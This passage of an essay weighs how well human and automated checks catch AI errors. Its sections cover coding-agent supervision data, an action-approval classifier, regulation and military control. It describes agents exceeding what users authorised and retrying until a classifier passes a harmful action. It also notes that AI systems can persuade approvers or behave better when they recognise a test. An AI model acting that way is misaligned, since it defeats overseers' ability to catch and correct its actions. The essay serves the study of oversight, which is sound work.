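In another test, the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people about those it was unsure of. This helped with some kinds of question but not with detecting deception. The AI split up the surface topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and never asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A machine that chooses what people check can therefore leave out the most important question.

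People were better than the AI at noticing manipulation but worse at finding technical threats. Experts might do better than these volunteers, at least in their own fields. But much stronger models than GPT-5-mini are now in use, and they probably make fewer of the mistakes a layperson can catch.

### How programmers supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on real work with agents. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

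Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Moray and Inagaki might call this good sampling. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt the agent, so interruptions could rise even if people paid less attention. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who disliked it may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. For these reasons, comparing new and experienced users doesn't measure the habituation effect.

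Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In 32% of interruptions, people gave the agent missing context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same data to mean that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often.

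Neither approvals nor interruptions show how many harmful actions people let through. To find out, researchers would have to examine a sample of uninterrupted turns afterward, and long turns and complex tasks would be especially useful to include. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. According to the studies Bainbridge cited, people can't keep watching for rare events that long. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

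Anthropic has also built an AI classifier that can approve or block actions in place of the user. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent exceeded what the user had authorized. If its decisions were final, it would be better than no check when more than about 0.5% of actions were harmful. But the agent usually only has to retry after a wrongly blocked action, so the classifier can be worthwhile even when harmful actions are much rarer.

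With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic says the classifier is arguably a step backward for people who carefully review every action, but it did not measure how many of the 52 cases those people would have caught.

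Retries also give the agent more chances to get a harmful action approved. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower, because the classifier would probably give similar attempts the same result. Still, the risk is a good reason for Anthropic's rule that the agent must stop and call in a person after three refusals in a row.

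### How AI oversight differs from checking a position

A navigation system shows the same position whether or not the surgeon is about to check it, but an AI agent can respond to its checker and may give persuasive reasons for approving a bad action. To prevent this, Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. In tests, it performed worse when it also received the results of those actions and the agent's explanations, which a human approver usually reads.

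Occasional checks are also less informative when the system can react to them. A surgeon who tests the display at random moments can estimate how often it is wrong the rest of the time, because testing doesn't change how often the frame slips. An AI system that recognizes a test can behave better during it, so its errors in tests may be a poor guide to its errors elsewhere.

Some AI outputs can be checked against a better reference than any surgeon has. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof, so a person doesn't have to find subtle mistakes in the reasoning. The person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended question. Such a tool can keep the share of errors caught very high even when the AI works quickly.

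Scientific claims are often harder to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of these systems, but had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

Other outputs have no agreed correct answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is harder to detect when people ask AI for ethical judgments or advice about life choices. A surgeon's main advantage is being able to compare the screen with a bone or blood vessel. People checking these outputs have no equivalent, so the argument from medicine is strongest here. Bainbridge's objection that the operator has been given an impossible task is also strongest for these outputs.

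Programmers fall in between, because they can test code by running it. But if the agent also wrote the tests, the code and the tests may share the same misunderstanding, much as two surgical displays can agree because they use the same registration. Unlike surgeons, programmers can undo many mistakes. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the nearly one million actions it sampled were irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. For reversible actions, a careful check afterward may be better than a hurried one beforehand.

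### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the current text of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much.

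Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or minimum time for a decision. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which could include how quickly people have to act. But making people aware that a system can fail may achieve little by itself. In the Berlin experiments, most students who had only been warned about missed alarms failed to notice the first one in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address requirements like Article 14's.

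The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose that each person independently catches 30% of wrong identifications and rejects 2% of right ones. Together they would catch 51% of wrong identifications and reject about 4% of right ones. Adding the second person would reduce total errors only if the machine were wrong more than 8.5% of the time. The stronger reason for the rule is that acting against the wrong person can do far more harm than delaying action against the right one.

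These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including remote identification, and from August 2, 2028, to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterward, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital could therefore use an older AI guidance system for years without Article 14 applying to it.

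In the United States, some medical software is exempt from regulation as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, replaced a January 6 version whose changes Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes as incremental. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software must meet four conditions to be exempt, one of which is that it does not analyze medical images. A program that locates a suspected nodule on a scan is therefore still regulated as a device, however much time the radiologist has to check it.

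Another condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA's position is that software intended for time-critical decisions might not allow such a review. The agency has not defined "time-critical," but an example in the guidance gives some idea. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a certain kind of program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart disease or stroke, but the requirements apply if the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

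The European rule requires the provider to equip someone to oversee the system. The American guidance, which is not binding, treats a shortage of time as a reason to regulate the software instead of relying on the professional's review alone. The evidence on hurried checking is limited, but it fits the American approach better. But regulation does not remove the need for checks. The 2021 TruDi recall concerned a regulated device, and the surgeon was still supposed to catch the error.

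Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* that surgical AI guides irreversible actions with no time to cross-check wrong recommendations. Yet they put navigation with real-time guidance in a moderate-risk category that relies on human oversight, which would be of little use if there were no time to cross-check. Their description is too sweeping for navigation, because a surgeon can usually stop and touch a landmark before drilling. It fits better where software identifies a structure just as the surgeon is about to cut it.

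### Human control of military AI

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not cover other weapons or specify what the person in control has to check.

Without such a standard, an officer who spends five seconds approving a machine-proposed target is formally in control but may catch hardly any errors. The lessons from surgery apply quite directly, because a proposed target is also a statement about where something is. An officer who looks only at the image the software used can notice that the software mistook a bus for a truck, but not that the image is an hour old or that its coordinates are wrong. To detect those errors, the officer needs evidence from another source and enough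 time to compare the two. Real control also requires the authority to refuse, which an officer who expects punishment for delaying an attack may not use.

### Whether required oversight gives false assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because the promise of oversight gives false assurance and shifts responsibility from the institution to the person checking. A critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

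Oversight could catch errors and still leave people worse off if a regulator overestimates how many it catches. Suppose a regulator allows uncorrected errors in at most 1% of a system's outputs. It approves a system that is wrong 2% of the time because it assumes that people will catch 60% of the errors, leaving 0.8%. If people actually catch 30%, the rate is 1.4%. The checkers prevent some harm, but the regulator would not have approved the system if it had known how few errors they would catch.

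Defenders of required oversight can reply that it has benefits besides a high catch rate, such as accountability. A patient harmed by a wrong display can ask a surgeon to explain what happened. That is a real benefit, but it is fair to blame the surgeon only if the surgeon had a reasonable chance of detecting the error. Otherwise the hospital and the manufacturer can escape responsibility for a system whose errors nobody could have caught.

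The power to stop a machine is also valuable, and it doesn't depend on finding subtle errors. The surgeons in Stockholm stopped using their navigation when it was off by 21 mm. This works only if the failure becomes obvious in time to act, which is more likely in a three-hour operation than when an agent deletes a database with one command.

Checking every request can be worthwhile even if it rarely prevents a disaster. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous request once in 10,000 times and reviewers refuse only a tenth of these. They would prevent one disaster per 100,000 requests. At five seconds per request, that would take about 139 hours, which is time well spent if the disaster would have destroyed a company's records. But the calculation assumes that reviewers still catch a tenth of disastrous requests after approving thousands of harmless ones. The prevalence effect, people's tendency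 to miss targets more often when they are rare, gives reason to doubt this.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight will work. He does not conclude that governments should simply remove people from decisions. His proposal seems the better rule for high-risk AI too, because it keeps the benefits that defenders point to without counting an untested checker as a safeguard. A company could collect such evidence by inserting harmful requests into an agent's work on a copy of a real project, then counting how many harmful and harmless requests its programmers refuse. The harmful requests would have to be rare, and the programmers as busy as usual, or the test would overestimate how many they catch in ordinary work.
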